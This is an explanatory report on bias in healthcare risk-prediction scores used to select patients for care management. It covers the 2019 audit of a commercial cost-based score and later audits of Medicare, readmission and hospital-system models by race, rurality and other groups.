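A programme can find the same share of future cases in two groups and still benefit one group more. Suppose the programme in the example equalises its false negative rates, so that it reaches 96 of the 150 future cases among the dually eligible and 64 of the 100 among the others. If care managers prevent a tenth of the stays among the dually eligible people they reach and a quarter among the others they reach, they avoid about 6% of all stays in the first group and 16% in the second.

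*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines a gap between predictions and results in a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter from a young child with a fever. An early version used race. A later version replaced race with the child's past infections and the length of the fever. The difference between Black and other children in the share of infections the calculator caught fell from 44 percentage points to 14.

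The researchers then gave each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1 and calculated the average value that each version's decisions would produce. The difference between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The test covered fewer than 300 children, and the estimated gap in outcomes shrank by more than half, so the improvement may be real. The values also came from the dollar cost of visits and treatment, which leaves out a child's pain. The study is more useful for its method, which requires researchers to state what each decision is worth to a patient before they call a model fair.

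### The case for predicting cost

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers record it for every member, in the same unit, and sicker people generally cost more. Many programmes depend on savings to pay their nurses, so it seems sensible to look for savings where spending is highest. Obermeyer and colleagues call using cost reasonable on these grounds and note that non-profit hospitals and government agencies have used it too.

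A defender of using cost can add that health measures have the same weakness. Coots and colleagues note that a diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses could underestimate risk in groups with less access to care. If doctors had recorded only 80% of the illness in Rosa's group, a count of diagnoses would disadvantage her exactly as much as cost does.

Predicted cost is an imperfect guide to savings, because a programme saves money only on spending that it can prevent. Suppose a man on dialysis costs $90,000 a year and care management would lower that by 2%, or $1,800. A woman with heart failure costs $30,000, and it would lower that by 20%, or $6,000. If a place in the programme costs $5,000, only hers would save more than it costs, though a cost score ranks him first. Obermeyer and colleagues report that care management mainly prevents sudden crises and increases spending on primary care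 and home help. Even a programme meant only to save money would therefore do better to rank people by predicted avoidable costs, and better still by predicted savings.

Savings can also conflict with need. If a care manager got Rosa all the care she needs, her costs would rise by $2,400, at least at first. An organisation that judges the programme by one year's spending therefore has a reason to leave her out, and changing the algorithm will not remove that reason.

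A label based on diagnoses misses undiagnosed need, but a cost label can miss more. People usually need a diagnosis before they receive planned treatment, so cost can reflect both missed diagnoses and missed treatment. Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of the need in Rosa's group and treat 89% of what they diagnose, so that cost reflects about 80% of the group's need, as in the original example. A cut-off of 10,000 units of diagnosed need would admit people in her group at about 11,100 units of actual need, compared with 12,500 under the cost label. This advantage would disappear if the gap in diagnosis were larger, or if plans searched only some members' charts for extra codes.

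A score that predicts avoidable hospital events may err in the opposite direction, because poor access to outpatient care tends to cause more of them. Such a score could help people like Rosa get a place in care management, but it would still miss those who stay away from hospitals altogether.

The best check on any of these labels is a measure of health that does not depend on who sees a doctor. For their diabetes example, Coots and colleagues used a national survey that included blood tests and questions about diagnoses. An insurer could not test every member this way, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a smaller group when testing everyone would cost too much. A few hundred home assessments, offered to members at random regardless of score, would begin to show whether people with the same predicted cost have the same need.

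## The 2019 audit of a commercial care-management score

Outsiders can rarely test a commercial risk score properly, because the companies that sell scores usually keep their formulas and data private. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, worked with a large academic hospital that used one of the most widely sold scores, and they could see the inputs, the label, the scores and what later happened to the patients. According to industry estimates at the time, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans each year.

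### The patients and the two cut-offs

The audit covered primary care patients whom the hospital treated under risk-based contracts from 2013 to 2015. These contracts gave the hospital a financial stake in the cost of the patients' care. The audit compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. Their average age was about 51. Commercial insurers covered 71.2% of the sample and Medicare the other 28.8%. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data contained about 100,000 patient-years, 11.9% of them from Black patients.

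The score used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its care management programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, it sent information to the primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit.

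### Sicker at the same score

To test the score against illness, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year the score was meant to predict. They then compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

A count of conditions depends on doctors having diagnosed them, so the researchers also used blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their average blood sugar (HbA1c) was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers did not count deaths at the hospital, but they estimate from earlier clinical research that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6%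 difference in death rates and the blood sugar gap a 30% difference. Only patients who came in for these tests have results, so the audit is less informative about people who avoid doctors.

Comparing selection rates alone would have missed the problem. It might even have made the score appear to favour Black patients, who made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off but 11.9% of the sample. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 1.90 chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for White patients, so a score that tracked illness would have selected more of them.

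### Nearly equal costs at the same score

The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared the scores with spending. At the median score, spending in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Among the 5% with the highest scores, it averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The score therefore predicted cost, as its developer had trained it to do, and would have passed an audit against cost.

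Both results can hold because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, about a quarter of the average White patient's $7,540. Having illnesses that were cheaper to treat explains only about a third of this difference, which was still $1,144 among people with the same specific illnesses. The rest matches the previous section's invented case of Walter and Rosa, who had unequal needs despite equal spending.

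At the same level of illness, Black patients had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This suggests that they received less planned care and more care after an illness had become serious.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport problems, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more recommended preventive care. The audit did not measure how much each cause contributed, but any of them would make cost understate Black patients' illness.

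### How the swap simulation reached 46.5%

The study's most striking figure comes from a simulation of what would happen if Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. It works by exchanging places:

1. Take a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it.
2. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, give that patient the White patient's place.
3. Continue until the next two patients in line are equally ill.

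At the 97th percentile, these swaps raise the share of automatically identified patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would move from White to Black patients.

The 46.5% figure is a poor forecast of what a better score would do. The simulation uses the conditions patients turned out to have, which no one could have known in advance. It also replaces healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, but never the reverse. People with the same score vary widely in health, so a one-way rule could probably produce some swaps even with an unbiased score. The figure is more useful as a sign of how much the two groups' health differed near the cut-off.

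### One set of patients, three labels

A more practical test is to train a new model on a different label and see whom it selects. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models the same way on two thirds of the data, without using race, and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. The researchers call the second label "avoidable" cost, although it is much broader than Maryland's list of avoidable events.

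The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last, even though each model did reasonably well at finding all three outcomes. A buyer who compared the three models only on accuracy might therefore have thought the choice of label hardly mattered.

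The second row weakens the argument for using total cost to save money, because care management seems to save money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays. The avoidable-cost model captured more of that spending than the total-cost model did, and it raised the Black share by about half. Even the chronic-conditions model captured almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model. The additional spending that the total-cost model captured was mostly of other kinds, which a care manager may not be able to reduce.

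The 26.7% should be compared with the 14.1% in the first row, not the commercial score's 17.7%, because the commercial score was trained on different, national data. The 26.7% is not necessarily the correct share, because counting conditions treats mild hypertension and heart failure as equal, and a patient with six well-controlled conditions may need a nurse less than a patient with two that are out of control. The experiment is strong evidence that the label matters, but it does not show which label best represents need.

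### What the doctors changed

Enrolment depended on more than the score. In the sample, 3% of people scored above the cut-off for automatic identification, but only 1.3% were enrolled in the programme. Even if everyone enrolled had scored above the cut-off, more than half of the people above it would not have been enrolled.

Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black. To see how much doctors had contributed, the researchers simulated other ways of filling the same number of places. In the second and third rows of this table, the number of people chosen at each score level matches actual enrolment:

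| How patients are chosen | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random within each score level | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions within each score level | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

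Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the score's bias. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). The people enrolled also had no more chronic conditions than people drawn at random from the same score levels, and their care cost about a third less.

These results are an imperfect test of doctors' judgement because enrolment also depended on which practice patients attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had continuous insurance. Doctors may also have chosen patients they thought a care manager could help, which neither cost nor a count of conditions measures. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a doctor's review will make up for a biased score. Clinicians' adjustments in the Oregon study also did not clearly improve the prediction of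 hospital stays.

### The maker's replication and reply

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product. New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a letter of 25 October 2019, according to Government Technology. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, makes it. The researchers took no money from the company and had no contact with it until they had finished the analysis.

The company then repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured people and found the same pattern. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

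The researchers and the company next changed the label but kept the inputs and the training method. The new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, reduced the excess from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a fall of 84%. That is impressive for a change that needed no new data and no special fairness technique. Some of the improvement was to be expected, however, because the new label was partly based on health, which the test also measured. An independent test might have compared blood pressure or laboratory results.

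Optum's public response was cooler: it appreciated the work but called the conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports on harm linked to AI. The company said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information meant to guide selection, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. In Healthcare Finance News, it welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The company also said the product contains more than 600 clinical measures for finding gaps in care, according to Government Technology.

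The dispute is about how customers used the score, not whether it predicted cost. The company has a reasonable point in principle, because a hospital that also used the clinical measures might select patients more fairly. But at the hospital in the audit, the cost score set both cut-offs, and the doctors' involvement barely changed the racial mix of the patients selected.

### Whether the product changed

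Little is publicly known about what Optum did with the new label. Obermeyer told senators in February 2024 that he had worked unpaid with the company's technical staff to rebuild the algorithm, and that the result was much less biased. But he said it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the new version or still selling the original for the same purpose (transcript in Senate Finance Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026).

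Obermeyer also told the senators that none of the companies with cost-predicting scores had publicly disavowed them, and that there was no evidence they had stopped using them. In his written testimony, he stated more firmly that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", but he did not list products or customers. During questioning, the committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, made a rough guess that 100 million patients were still affected. Obermeyer, whose estimate for 2019 was up to 150 million patients a year, repeated that the scores were still in use but did not confirm that figure.

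(Obermeyer had by then co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offers a free service for testing the accuracy and fairness of algorithms.)

Buyers have also disclosed little. In 2019, eight of the largest health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries all declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. A hospital that uses such a score today would need to ask its supplier exactly what the current version predicts.

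### How far the result applies to Medicare

The audit covered one hospital, and fewer than three in ten of its patients were in Medicare. The main results combine these patients with commercially insured patients, most of whom were much younger than the typical Medicare beneficiary. The company's replication covered far more people, but all had commercial insurance, so it provides no evidence about Medicare beneficiaries.

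The gap might be larger among older people because they have had longer to build up untreated illness, or smaller because more of them are in the last year of life, when spending can be very high whatever care they received before. Franklin's developers report that spending on minority patients was lower than on White patients with similar clinical risk under the machine-learning model described earlier. This makes the same kind of bias plausible in Medicare but doesn't show how large it is.

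*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used a nationally representative survey and found that models trained to predict high spending carried over racial bias in the same way, which makes it less likely that the pattern was limited to one hospital. The survey is not specific to Medicare.

In September 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman ran a more direct test for Medicare. It applied the audit's definition of bias to two risk models, using claims data from CMS, and found no sign that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Milliman had an interest in the result because the models were its own. The result also depends heavily on how sickness is measured. If the score and the measure of sickness both use the same claims diagnoses, a patient with an undiagnosed illness will look healthy on both. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume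 that every Medicare score has the bias found in 2019.

The small proportion of Black patients in the audit is less of a concern. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the audit, told Scientific American that the proportion reflected the data that exist. The audit included more than 6,000 Black patients, so the difference in illness between Black and White patients at the automatic cut-off was very unlikely to be due to chance.

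The finding is less certain for other groups. Obermeyer told senators that poorer and rural patients face the same problem because they too receive less care than they need. The reasoning is sound, but the 2019 audit's main analysis included only Black and White patients. Mark Sendak of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation told the same hearing that there were almost no studies of bias against disabled people in the algorithms then in use. This is a large gap for Medicare, which covers many people under 65 because of a disability.

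### The 2026 search for hidden errors

Privacy rules prevented Obermeyer and colleagues from publishing the patients' records, so they released synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble the real ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used these data to test the effect of adding inputs. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues used them in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom* (2026) to examine whether the score's average accuracy hid opposite errors among different kinds of patients.

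Their method sorts patients into "pockets" of people with similar predictors of illness. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees, learned to predict the number of chronic conditions from 148 facts about the previous year. Patients who often ended up in the same branches of the trees went into the same pocket. The method did not use race or sex to form the pockets. The researchers formed the pockets using one part of the 48,784 patient-years and measured errors on another, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for findings.

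The commercial score does not predict illness directly, so Modenesi and colleagues first converted each score into an expected number of conditions. After that conversion, the score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions and patients had 1.36. This match is not much of an achievement for the score, because the conversion was itself fitted to patients' actual illness. The errors within the pockets are more informative:

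- **Patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions**, about a third of patient-years, had 0.78 more conditions on average than predicted.
- **Patients in the other four pockets** had between 0.19 and 0.72 fewer than predicted. The largest error was for people with higher past costs but no routine laboratory tests, who had 0.20 conditions on average compared with a prediction of 0.92.

That error may be smaller than it looks, because some of the people without laboratory tests may have had undiagnosed illnesses. Grouping patients a second way showed a more serious problem. Among the 3% of patient-years with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, the score predicted 4.3 conditions but patients had 7.7. These are presumably the patients most important for a care management programme to find.

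The pockets also partly explain the racial gap. Overall, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. The hypertension pocket, where the score was too low for both groups, contained 49% of Black patient-years but 33% of White patient-years. Even within that pocket, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Raising the scores of everyone with hypertension and many conditions would therefore help a larger share of Black patients but leave much of the gap in place.

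Changing the label reduced the racial gap more. Modenesi and colleagues trained two simple models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or chronic conditions. The gap was 0.47 conditions smaller with the model that predicted chronic conditions. An overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained, but the researchers detected no gap within any pocket.

They also compared women with men. Their own cost model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, and the gap appeared in all five pockets. A programme that used this model would tend to rank women above equally ill men. The commercial score had a gap of only 0.11, which the researchers detected only in the full sample. The health-label model showed no such gap.

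Modenesi and colleagues' cost model predicted the logarithm of spending, which gives small bills a lot of weight. Women could therefore score higher because they see a doctor more regularly, which may explain why the model's gap was so much larger. Because the data were synthetic, the hospital's real patients might not show the same gap, and the sample was too young to show whether Medicare beneficiaries would. But a programme building its own cost model could check for the gap with information it already has, since every Medicare claim can be linked to the patient's sex.

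## Audits of other scores since 2019

The 2019 audit examined a score trained on cost, in patients whose average age was about 51. Researchers have since tested scores that predict hospital stays, emergency visits and readmissions, sometimes in older people, but such audits are still uncommon. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four readmission scores, including one from the widely used Johns Hopkins ACG system. No outside validation study of these scores had compared their accuracy for Black and White patients.

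### Maryland's test of its own model

In 2024 five researchers tested Maryland's Pre-AH model for bias by race and sex. The model scored Traditional Medicare beneficiaries at practices in the Maryland Primary Care Program on their risk of an avoidable hospital stay or emergency visit in the following month. The Hilltop Institute reports that the researchers used a "simple bias assessment methodology" and found no evidence of meaningful bias. Four of the five worked at the institute, which built and runs the model, so the audit was not independent. The institute's summary gives no results by group and does not define "meaningful".

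A simple test for this kind of bias checks whether Black and White patients with about the same score have avoidable events at the same rate. Part of such a test is easy for Pre-AH to pass, because race is one of its inputs. Fitting a logistic regression means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely. For an input that is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, the best weight satisfies this condition:

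Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0, summed over all Black patients in the training data

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if patient *i* had an event that month and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is the predicted probability. The predicted number of events among Black patients therefore equals the recorded number. The same is true for women, dually eligible people and people who first joined Medicare for a reason other than age, since Goetschius and colleagues list an input for each group in the January 2026 version. Asian and Native American patients share a baseline with White patients, so the fitting guarantees a match only for the baseline group as a whole.

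A fitted model's predictions can still be wrong at some levels of the score or in later months, so an audit is most useful when it checks for both kinds of error.

Even a thorough comparison with recorded events would miss people who needed a hospital and did not go. Suppose 10,000 people in each of two groups have a score of 1%, and 100 people in each group have a recorded event. If another 30 people in the second group need hospital care but stay at home, that group's true rate of need is 1.3%. The score would still appear accurate for both groups, because each has a recorded rate of 1%.

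Records can also understate illness among people who do reach a hospital. The University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data helps prevent AI from amplifying racial disparity* describes a study in which medical testing rates were up to 4.5% higher for White patients than for Black patients of the same age and sex with the same complaint and urgency. An untested patient may leave undiagnosed, and a model trained on the records would count them as healthier than they are.

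The published finding on Pre-AH concerns agreement with its own label, avoidable hospital events. The commercial score in the 2019 audit would also have passed a test against its own label, cost. Pre-AH's result is more reassuring because avoidable hospital events reflect ill health more closely than cost does, but a comparison with blood pressure, disability or deaths could turn out differently.

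### The payment score tested against deaths

Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, made that kind of comparison for the CMS-HCC score. They used diagnoses from 2018 and outcomes from 2019 for a national sample of 4,170,277 people in Traditional Medicare, 21% of them rural. The score predicts spending, but they also counted deaths, which Medicare records whether or not a person saw a doctor.

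The score predicted too much spending for rural people. Its predictions averaged $8,112 for those without Medicaid, whose actual spending averaged $7,924, and $12,810 for the dually eligible, whose actual spending averaged $11,599. Predictions for urban people were close to their actual spending. Lower rural prices explain some of the error, but rural spending was still overpredicted relative to urban spending when the researchers applied standard prices. Rural people therefore seem to have received less care than urban people with similar records.

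They were also more likely to die. The researchers trained a second model to predict death from the same inputs (age, sex and the diagnosis categories in the payment score).

| Group | Predicted deaths in 2019 | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, not dually eligible | 3.41% | 3.69% |
| Urban, not dually eligible | 3.61% | 3.50% |
| Rural, dually eligible | 5.53% | 6.73% |
| Urban, dually eligible | 5.96% | 5.59% |

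Among 1,000 dually eligible rural people, 12 more died than the model predicted. The gap was larger in the half with the highest predicted spending, who are likely to be near the top of a care management list. Their death rate was 2.34 percentage points above the prediction (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 3.94).

This is the closest parallel in a Medicare population to the 2019 finding, though the disadvantaged group is rural rather than Black. A programme that ranked people by CMS-HCC score would tend to rank rural people too low for how ill they are. Death is still an imperfect measure of who needs a care manager, since some people at high risk of dying need hospice care more than a monthly call.

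Parikh and colleagues mainly blame weights trained on spending, but their results suggest that this is only part of the problem. The second model, whose weights were trained on deaths, still predicted too few deaths among rural people. Changing the training label would therefore not be enough if the inputs stayed the same. Rural doctors may record fewer of their patients' illnesses, or rural people may face dangers that diagnosis codes do not capture, such as a long drive to an emergency department.

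### UC Davis and its BE-FAIR review

UC Davis Health, a university health system in California, built a model to help its care managers find patients. The model uses 31 inputs from claims and health records to predict an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit within 12 months. Staff review patients who score 60% or more and, with guidance from primary care clinicians, decide whom to contact.

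Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, tested the model on 114,311 patients with an average age of 43. They compared predictions made from data up to October 2021 with events over the next year. BE-FAIR is their nine-step procedure for finding and reducing bias, from planning a model to monitoring its use.

At a given score, Black and Hispanic patients had more hospital stays than White patients, and people in the less healthy half of neighbourhoods, as ranked by a California index of living conditions, had more than people in the healthier half. Multiracial, Asian American and Pacific Islander patients also had more events than their scores predicted. The study's abstract describes these events as hospital stays, but its results section describes them as emergency visits. The researchers detected no such difference between men and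 women.

The scores were too high for everyone, so "under-predicted" here means relative to White patients. The developers had trained the model on equal numbers of people with and without an event, which made events look far more common than they are. Among patients who scored at least 60%, at most 32% of White patients and at most 57% of Black patients had either kind of event.

The results for hospital stays alone show how much the choice of test matters:

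| Group | Had a hospital stay | Had a stay, among those scoring 60% or more | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 20.1% | 61% |
| Black | 8.9% | 33.5% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 25.2% | 65% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 20.5% | 70% |
| Least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods | 6.9% | 26.0% | 54% |
| Healthiest quarter of neighbourhoods | 3.0% | 17.9% | 73% |

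Black patients' scores were too low compared with White patients' scores, yet among patients who went on to have a stay, the model missed a smaller share of Black patients than of White patients. Black patients had twice as many stays, so more of them scored above the cut-off even though their scores understated their risk. Raising their scores to correct the calibration would widen the gap in false negative rates. Hispanic patients fared worse than White patients on both calibration and false negative rates.

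The team kept the cut-off at 60%, partly because of the number of outreach staff and partly because it judged that this cut-off reduced bias for some groups. Instead, it changed how staff worked with patients. Staff called at different times of the month because patients had said that other demands made it hard to answer the phone. They also received training in how racism and mistrust affect patients' willingness to take part, and in collecting data from people with memory problems. Standard text in the health record helped staff explain to patients that a model had identified them.

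These changes may have helped, but Gupta and colleagues do not report whether more people from the under-predicted groups enrolled afterwards. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that a health system can find such differences than that it can remove them. The researchers also excluded 31,470 people, more than a fifth of the original group, because their race, neighbourhood or other data were missing. They found no important differences between the people they excluded and those they kept, but people with no address on file are probably among the hardest for a care manager to reach.

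### Readmission scores in Maryland and Florida

Hospitals use readmission scores to decide which patients get extra help, such as a follow-up call or better discharge planning. These scores predict unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, tested three of them on 10.6 million adult discharges from 2016 to 2019, including patients with all types of insurance and those with none.

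Two of the scores, LACE and HOSPITAL, are short points systems that hospital staff can apply at discharge. The researchers had to leave two blood tests out of HOSPITAL because the discharge data did not include them. The third, CMS's readmission measure, uses age and more than 100 other variables. The researchers tested it with its published weights and again after retraining it on half of the relevant discharges.

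Each cell gives the rate for White patients first and Black patients second:

| Score | False negatives, Maryland | False positives, Maryland | False negatives, Florida | False positives, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 72% / 63% | 11% / 16% | 71% / 60% | 12% / 18% |
| HOSPITAL | 75% / 69% | 10% / 12% | 71% / 59% | 12% / 14% |
| CMS, published weights | 34% / 24% | 43% / 54% | 47% / 28% | 34% / 47% |
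| CMS, retrained | 31% / 26% | 31% / 35% | 41% / 28% | 30% / 38% |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a readmission whom the score flagged anyway. Every score missed a larger share of the White patients who returned, and flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did not. The pattern was the same for higher-income and low-income areas, with low-income patients in the position of Black patients. (The LACE gap in false negatives between Black and White patients in Maryland was not statistically significant.)

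These results do not reliably show bias against White patients or wasted help for Black patients, although they may appear to. Black patients had higher readmission rates (12.8% compared with 11.1% in Maryland, and 17.1% compared with 13.9% in Florida), so a score that reflects higher risk will flag more of them. Some of those flagged will not be readmitted, which raises the false positive rate.

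The published rates imply that Black patients flagged by LACE were readmitted at least as often as flagged White patients. In Maryland, about 25% of flagged Black patients and 24% of flagged White patients were readmitted, and in Florida about 32% and 27%. A hospital that flagged fewer Black patients to equalise the false positive rates would withdraw help from people whose risk was at least as high as that of flagged White patients.

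Wang and colleagues add that some patients counted as false positives may have needed hospital care but not gone to a hospital. Black and low-income patients had more serious illnesses and longer stays, which fits this explanation. They also suggest that White and better-off patients may return to hospital even when their risk is not high. Discharge records alone cannot confirm either idea.

Retraining made the CMS measure more accurate and narrowed the racial gap in false negatives. In Maryland, its c-statistic rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and the gap fell from 10 percentage points to 5. In Florida, the gap fell from 18 points to 13.

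The gaps also differed between hospitals and were generally smaller in those with more Black patients, but smaller gaps do not mean that these hospitals gave better care. In Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, errors were equal for Black and White patients, and both groups had above-average readmission rates.

### Uninsured patients in New York

The public hospital system NYC Health + Hospitals built a score to predict future use of hospital and emergency care, based partly on past use, insurance and social conditions. *Homegrown Safety Net System Predictive Model for Risk Stratification* (Li, NewtonDame and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 250,191 adults and flagged the 5% with the highest scores. Among patients who became heavy users of care, the score missed 64.5% of White patients, 71% of Black patients, 81.8% of Hispanic patients and 91.1% of uninsured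 Hispanic patients.

The researchers conclude that the score was not biased against Black patients, who made up 44.4% of those flagged and 40.5% of actual heavy users. The false negative rates make that conclusion less clear. The problem for Hispanic patients is clearer, and lack of insurance seems to explain part of it. Medicare beneficiaries are insured, but those who rarely see a doctor may be just as hard to identify with a score like this as uninsured patients.

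### Why the audits disagree

| Score | People tested | Label | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial score, 2019 audit | One hospital's patients, 28.8% in Medicare | Cost | Illness | Black patients sicker at the same score |
| Pre-AH | Traditional Medicare, Maryland | Avoidable hospital events | Recorded events | No meaningful race or sex bias |
| CMS-HCC | Traditional Medicare, national | Spending | Spending and deaths | Rural spending too high, rural deaths too low |
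| UC Davis | Patients of all ages | Hospital stay or emergency visit | Recorded events | Black, Hispanic and poorer-area patients under-predicted |
| Readmission scores | Adult discharges, two states | Unplanned readmission | Recorded readmissions | More White patients missed, more Black patients flagged without a readmission |
| New York | Adults in a public hospital system | Heavy use of acute care | Recorded use | Hispanic patients missed most often |

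Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared the scores with. Only the 2019 and CMS-HCC audits used a measure of health separate from the label, and both found a group that was sicker than its scores suggested. The others mostly checked whether a score predicted recorded use of care equally well across groups. A score can pass that check even if its label understates need, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 2019 finding.

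The choice of label also affects which patients rank highest. In the 2019 audit, Black patients had lower total costs than equally ill White patients but higher costs for emergency visits. A score trained on emergency and hospital use should therefore rank them higher than a score trained on cost does. This may explain why results for Black patients were better in some of the later tests, although the audits did not test cost and hospital labels on the same people.

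A score's inputs can correct or worsen an error. Pre-AH includes race, which makes its average prediction for Black patients match their recorded events. The CMS-HCC score has no input for rural residence, so its predictions for rural beneficiaries may not match their recorded spending.

Age differences also limit the comparisons. In the readmission data, Black patients were on average 7 years younger than White patients in Maryland and 12 years younger in Florida, so age may explain some of the racial gap. The UC Davis audit included children and young adults. For Black Medicare beneficiaries, the reassuring evidence comes from developers testing their own products, Hilltop with Pre-AH and Milliman with its models in 2020. Neither result rules out illness that the claims did not record.

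### Groups without an audit

No published audit appears to test a care management score used by a Medicare Advantage plan or an ACO for bias by dual eligibility, disability, rural residence or language. The CMS-HCC study provides the closest evidence on rural residence, but it covers a payment score in Traditional Medicare.

That study cannot show whether scores are too low for dually eligible people as a whole. Before comparing rural with urban people, Parikh and colleagues scaled the predictions to match average spending within each Medicaid group, which removed any overall error for each group. About 15% of the sample had joined Medicare because of a disability, but the study did not report their results separately. The same data could probably support an audit of this group.

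Maryland's model gives extra weight to dual eligibility and to having joined Medicare before age 65, so its average predictions for these groups should match their recorded events. However, its published performance tables do not show results for these groups separately.

Language is harder to test because the data used in claims-based models may not record it. Pre-AH has no input for a patient's language. The version for people outside the Primary Care Program uses the share of foreign-born residents in an area, and a higher share lowers the score. This may predict hospital visits correctly, but if some residents stay away because nobody at the hospital speaks their language, the language barrier that lowers their scores might also be why they need a care manager.

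## Fairer scores tested on past data

A developer who finds that a score ranks some group too low can train the model on a different label, change how the model fits the data, or change its inputs. Researchers usually test these corrections by recalculating scores from old records and checking who would have ranked higher. Few of these tests have involved Medicare beneficiaries, and the largest that did examined payments to plans, not selection for care management.

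### Spotting a bad label before building a model

In the 2019 audit, changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The researchers could tell that cost was the wrong label because they had years of records and laboratory results. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose AEquity, a check that a developer can run on only a small sample before building the model.

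The researchers tested AEquity on 1,024 records from the 2019 audit's public data, balanced between Black and White patients. For each possible label, they took the high-risk patients and used an autoencoder to measure how hard each racial group's records were to learn. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It gets better at rebuilding as it trains on more records, and AEquity uses the shape of that improvement to estimate how many records the network needs from each group. A large difference between the groups suggests that the label picks out different kinds of patients in each.

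AEquity reports its estimates on a scale where each extra point means twice as many records are needed. With total cost as the label, high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47 points (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. The researchers also found a clear difference with avoidable cost, but detected none with chronic conditions (−0.04 to 0.16). The check therefore supported the same label as the 2019 audit, chronic conditions, using about 2% of the public records.

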